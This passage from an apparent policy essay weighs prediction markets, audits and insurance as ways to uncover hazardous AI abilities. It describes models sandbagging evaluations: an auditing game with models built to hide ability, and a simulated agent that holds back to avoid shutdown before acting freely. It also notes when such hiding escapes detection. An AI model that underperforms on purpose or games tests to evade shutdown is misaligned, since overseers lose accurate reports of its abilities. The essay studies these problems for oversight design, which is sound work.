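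In the first phase, the auditing team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal states, but couldn't train them. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the team's final probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Actually sandbagging? | After phase one | After phase two |
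|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |

The team classified only one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After phase one, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. If it had bet its probabilities under the logarithmic rule, with *b* = $10 and a starting price of 0.5, it would have lost $59 in the first phase and $35 in the second. The team may not have fully believed its numbers, because winning required at least 90% on each sandbagging model and at most 50% on each of the others. Taylor and colleagues think it probably exaggerated to improve its chances. A single prize causes the same distortion in a forecasting contest.

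The false alarms matter as much as the missed model. Yew was a small, weak model that the first team had made to look larger, and the auditors mistook its real weakness for sandbagging. In the first phase, they correctly flagged one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. A regulator that fined developers on evidence like this would punish honest developers more often than dishonest ones, so no fine could deter concealment.

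Training the models revealed sandbagging much better than questioning them did. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models recovered their full performance on the tests where they had been underperforming. The auditors found this for Cedar during the game, but the researchers found it for Oak only afterwards, because the auditors had run out of time. Training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging. Baobab's score on a set of difficult science questions rose by 10 percentage points, so the auditors kept suspecting it. The size of an improvement can also mislead, since Oak gained about 35 points on a test where it had been underperforming by only 13.

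This makes training more useful for deciding on restrictions than for punishing concealment. A regulator that only needs to know how dangerous a model could be can use the model's score after training, without deciding whether anyone cheated. But the regulator needs correct answers to train the model on, and may not have them for a hazardous task that no person or model has completed.

Taylor and colleagues had one auditing team and ten models, including those in a practice game, so they don't estimate detection rates. In the practice game, which used simpler models, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other and raised no false alarms. The main game simulates sandbagging by a developer who sets out to deceive. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal the sandbagging, or harder, because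 it might resist training.

### Detecting sandbagging from scores alone

Taylor and colleagues also cite earlier findings that leading models can recognise some evaluations and behave differently in them. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) study what an agent would do if it fully understood its evaluation. Their simulated agent takes 50 tests, each scored from 0 for a safe answer to 90 for an extremely dangerous one. The agent aims for high scores, but the evaluator shuts it down if its total reaches a limit. If it stays below the limit, it can then act freely for a fixed period. Dyer and colleagues prove that such an agent will hold back when its total gets close enough to the limit, and will start sooner if it expects a longer free period.

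They then try to distinguish this agent from one that is simply weak, using only the sequence of scores **r**. The test compares two probabilities:

P(**r** | the agent is weak) / P(**r** | the agent is sandbagging).

If the ratio is high, the auditor concludes that the agent is weak. For example, with a limit of 1,000 points, the sandbagging agent takes roughly five to ten of its most dangerous actions before it starts holding back. Each of these actions scores 90 with a probability of 75%, compared with 1% for the weak agent's actions. One score of 90 multiplies the odds that the agent is sandbagging rather than weak by 75, and two multiply them by 5,625.

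In simulations with 10,000 runs of each kind, the test was almost perfect when the limit was 500 points. When the limit was 100, which allows only one extremely dangerous answer, the test was almost useless, even if the agent expected only 100 steps of freedom. A limit that strict forces the agent to act weak almost from the start, so its scores look like those of a weak agent. This is a problem for regulators, who will want strict limits on the abilities that matter most.

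Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from learning how strict the limit is or how long it will be free. They have tried the method only on simulated agents whose behaviour they could calculate exactly. A real model that knew about the test could hold back in a way the formula doesn't account for.

### Leaked tests

Benchmark scores can also be too high because models may have seen the questions during training. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found more than 45% overlap between training data and some question-answering benchmarks. In another experiment, GPT-4 could fill in hidden answers from a widely used exam-style benchmark 57% of the time, well above chance. The paper also complains that developers can choose to report only their favourable results, and that nobody supervises the tests as an invigilator would an exam.

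They propose secret questions, a sealed computing environment and regular replacement of part of the question bank. The organisers would publish old questions for checking, but never score new submissions on them. In a test of hazardous capabilities, secrecy also keeps a developer from training its model to fail the regulator's questions. A market needs the same secrecy, because someone who has seen a leaked test can fix the result and bet on it.

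### What existing markets have done

The clearest example of betting on model quality is still Delphi, where people bet on which of several models will win a competition. Under the rules in Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025), a share in a model pays one token if that model wins and nothing otherwise. A fixed evaluation program scores each model on a fixed dataset, and the highest score wins, with a rule for ties. Gensyn says it commits to the program and the data before trading opens, so nobody can change them afterwards.

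Gensyn planned to start by publishing the evaluation results. Later, several independent computers would be able to run the same evaluation, and a referee would find the first step where their results differed. The company describes this as a way to settle bets without human judgement, but it was still a plan when the document appeared. The document gives no trading volume, accuracy record or history of disputes, so it is evidence that such a market can exist, but not that its prices are reliable.

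Gensyn's fee example helps explain why an audit market would need a subsidy. The operator is willing to lose up to 40,000 tokens and charges a 1% fee on each trade, so traders would have to exchange about 4 million tokens before the fees covered the maximum loss. An audit market with a handful of specialist traders is unlikely to come close to that volume.

Polymarket and Kalshi don't take this risk. As Gensyn notes, they match buyers with sellers, so there can be little trading when few people are interested. A public market on which company has the best model also needs a definition of "best". If it uses a leaderboard, traders are forecasting the leaderboard, including any advantage a company gets from testing many private variants. That forecast may interest investors, but it provides very little information about hazardous abilities.

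### The comparison

| | Direct testing | Prediction market |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | The model's behaviour under test and, with enough access, its internals and company records | Whatever traders know, including inside knowledge and experience with earlier models |
| Who bears the cost | Usually the developer, who pays the auditor | The principal pays a subsidy, and traders pay to run their forecasting models |
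| Access needed | Anything from ordinary queries to weights, logs and staff | None for traders, but the principal needs access to settle the bets |
| Exposure to concealment | High for ordinary tests, lower if auditors can train the model | Traders forecast the test result, so any flaw in the test carries over to the price |
| Speed | Weeks to years | Possibly days for a price, but traders wait for the test to get paid |
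| Rare severe risks | Auditors can test for abilities that would make a disaster possible | Rewards are tiny, and bets on the disaster itself may never settle usefully |
| Legal usability | State laws recognise auditors, and an audit report gives reasons | A price comes without reasons, and these laws give it no particular role |

Forecasting a rare disaster earns a trader very little. Suppose the price is 0.1% and a trader finds that the true probability is 0.2%. That doubling of the estimated risk could matter a great deal to a regulator, but at *b* = $10 the trader expects to earn less than half a cent. The trader may also be unable to collect if the disaster happens.

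A market seems better than direct testing when knowledge about a model is scattered. Customers, former employees and independent researchers may each have noticed something that an auditor wouldn't think to ask about, and a market lets them come forward without the regulator having to find them. Direct testing is better when the important evidence is inside the company, since most traders will never see it.

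### Why the bets still need tests

Judges, peers and the traders' own questions can settle some bets, but a physical or technical test most reliably settles questions about what a model can do. The market then predicts the result of that test. If the audited model can finish 12 of the network exercises but will complete only 5 in the test, a trader who knows this should bet that it will finish fewer than 8. The trader will make money and the price will accurately predict the test result, but the regulator will release a dangerous model.

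The regulator can avoid this by asking instead whether a copy of the model will finish 8 exercises after auditors train it on one correct demonstration. A trader who knows about hidden ability can then profit by revealing it. The answer may overstate what the model can do without further training, but that is reasonable if outsiders might obtain the weights and train the model themselves.

### A design that uses both

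This more thorough test is expensive, so the regulator needs to choose where to use it. Suppose it has 400 questions, each about a different hazardous task, and the audited model can really do 20 of the tasks. One thorough test costs $10,000, and the regulator has $400,000, enough for 40 tests. It could proceed like this:

1. It opens betting on every question at a price of 0.05 and asks whether the model will pass the thorough test.
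2. After betting closes, it draws 20 questions at random, runs those tests and pays only the bets on those questions.
3. It uses the other 20 tests on the remaining questions with the highest prices. These results affect its decision about the model, but not the payments.

Paying bets only on the random draw avoids the manipulation that arises when prices determine which bets count. A trader may still change where the extra tests go, but this can't make its bets more profitable.

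Suppose a firm's forecasting model flags 80% of the tasks that the audited model can do and 10% of those that it can't. It flags 54 questions, 16 of them about dangerous abilities that the audited model has, so it gives each flagged question a probability of about 0.30 and each of the others about 0.01. If the firm bets according to these probabilities, the 20 extra tests find about six dangerous abilities and the random tests find one. The table shows how much these results depend on forecast quality.

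| Share of dangerous tasks flagged | Share of other tasks flagged | Found by the 20 extra tests | Found by all 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 20% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| No better than chance | | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The forecasts are cheap if the firm already owns the model. Suppose the model costs $5 a question to run. Since only one bet in 20 counts, *b* must exceed about $1,600 on the tested questions to cover that cost. With *b* = $2,000, the regulator expects to pay about $2,500 in total, a quarter of the cost of one test, though its maximum loss is $120,000. The firm's profit is less than $500, which is too little to persuade anyone to build a forecasting model. To cover a $50,000 training run as well, the regulator would have to pay about $52,000 on average, or the price of five tests. With five fewer extra tests, it would still expect to find 5.4 dangerous abilities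 instead of two. However, its maximum loss would rise to about $2.5 million, more than six times its testing budget.

Ordinary tests may be a better use of the money. If they cost $1,000 each, the regulator could run all 400 for the same $400,000. They would find all 20 dangerous abilities if the model hid none of them. The combined design finds more only if the model hides at least 14 of the 20. A regulator that expects little concealment should therefore run the ordinary tests without a market.

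The developer can also try to push down the prices of the tasks it wants to hide. Even if this diverts every extra test, the random tests still have a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 20 abilities. If restrictions would cost the developer $50 million and there is no reward for disclosure, a penalty of about $77 million would then be enough to deter concealment. If nobody manipulates the prices and the forecasts are good, the regulator is almost certain to find at least one ability, and the penalty need only be slightly more than $50 million. Both figures assume that the thorough test always reveals the hidden ability, which nobody has shown for a model trained to resist it.

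### The case for audits without markets

Instead of running a market, a regulator could ask an auditor which 20 questions to test. An auditor who has read the developer's logs will often know more than outside traders, and its confidentiality agreement would probably prevent it from trading. The regulator would also avoid having to write 400 precise questions, check who is trading and explain to a court why it relied on a price.

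This argument is strong when the regulator already knows who has the relevant information. The regulator can still pay one or two auditors using a proper scoring rule on a random sample of questions, which rewards accurate advice without an open market, but those auditors can't also run the tests. An open market is more useful when the regulator doesn't know who has noticed a problem, or suspects that every qualified auditor depends on the developer for work.

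Developers may also have reasons to accept an audit that are unrelated to betting. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies overseen by the government certify developers that choose to take part. In return, developers would get protection from some lawsuits over harm that their customers cause, which could be worth far more to them than any market reward. But because the protection depends on certification, a developer still gains by looking safer than it is, and the protection reduces what it would pay if its safety claims turned out to be wrong.

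Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them, which is also a problem for any direct test. Markets have the same problem, because a market settled by an outdated method provides information only about what that method measures. At most, prices can show a regulator sooner that traders expect a new model to do much better than the last one.

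### Insurance as a rival

The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to carry liability insurance instead of letting them choose their own auditors. An insurer risks its own capital on its assessment of the developer, so it can lose a lot of money if its forecasting model is poor. Suppose it sells a policy that pays $1 billion after a disaster, and estimates the annual probability at 0.1%. Ignoring overheads, it charges $1 million a year. If the true probability is 0.2%, it loses an average of $1 million a year, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for a model that corrects the mistake. A trader in the logarithmic market earned less than half a cent for the same correction. To match the insurer's incentive, *b* would have to be about $2.6 billion.

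An insurer can also influence what its customers do. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe how owners of commercial buildings put on new roofs to get lower premiums, and see a similar effect in cyber insurance. Another piece from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of an insurer that covers most of a neighbourhood and so benefits when one house becomes less likely to set fire to the next. Similarly, a company that insured several AI developers would gain from safety research that no single developer would pay for.

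However, insurance only transfers costs that the developer would otherwise bear. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without legal liability, since a company that can't lose a lawsuit has little to insure. Ball's protection from lawsuits would therefore weaken the insurer's incentive along with the developer's. An insurer also can't lose more than it owns. If it has $5 billion and a disaster costs $500 billion, it bears 1% of the loss and has too little reason to prevent the rest.

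Insurers also have trouble setting a price. Tomei and colleagues point out that models are hard to inspect, that the law on who pays is unsettled, and that many businesses build on the same few models, so one fault could cause many claims at once. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers already exclude harm caused by AI, and they see audits as a source of the data insurers lack. A commentary in Fortune (2026) also expects independent verification to help an insurance market form.

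A developer can hide things from an insurer that relies on audits, just as it can from the regulator. If premiums rise with a model's measured ability to do harm, the developer has another reason to keep that measurement low. The insurer could refuse to pay if it discovers the concealment, but by then the harm has happened, and the victims would have to recover their losses from a developer that may not have the money.
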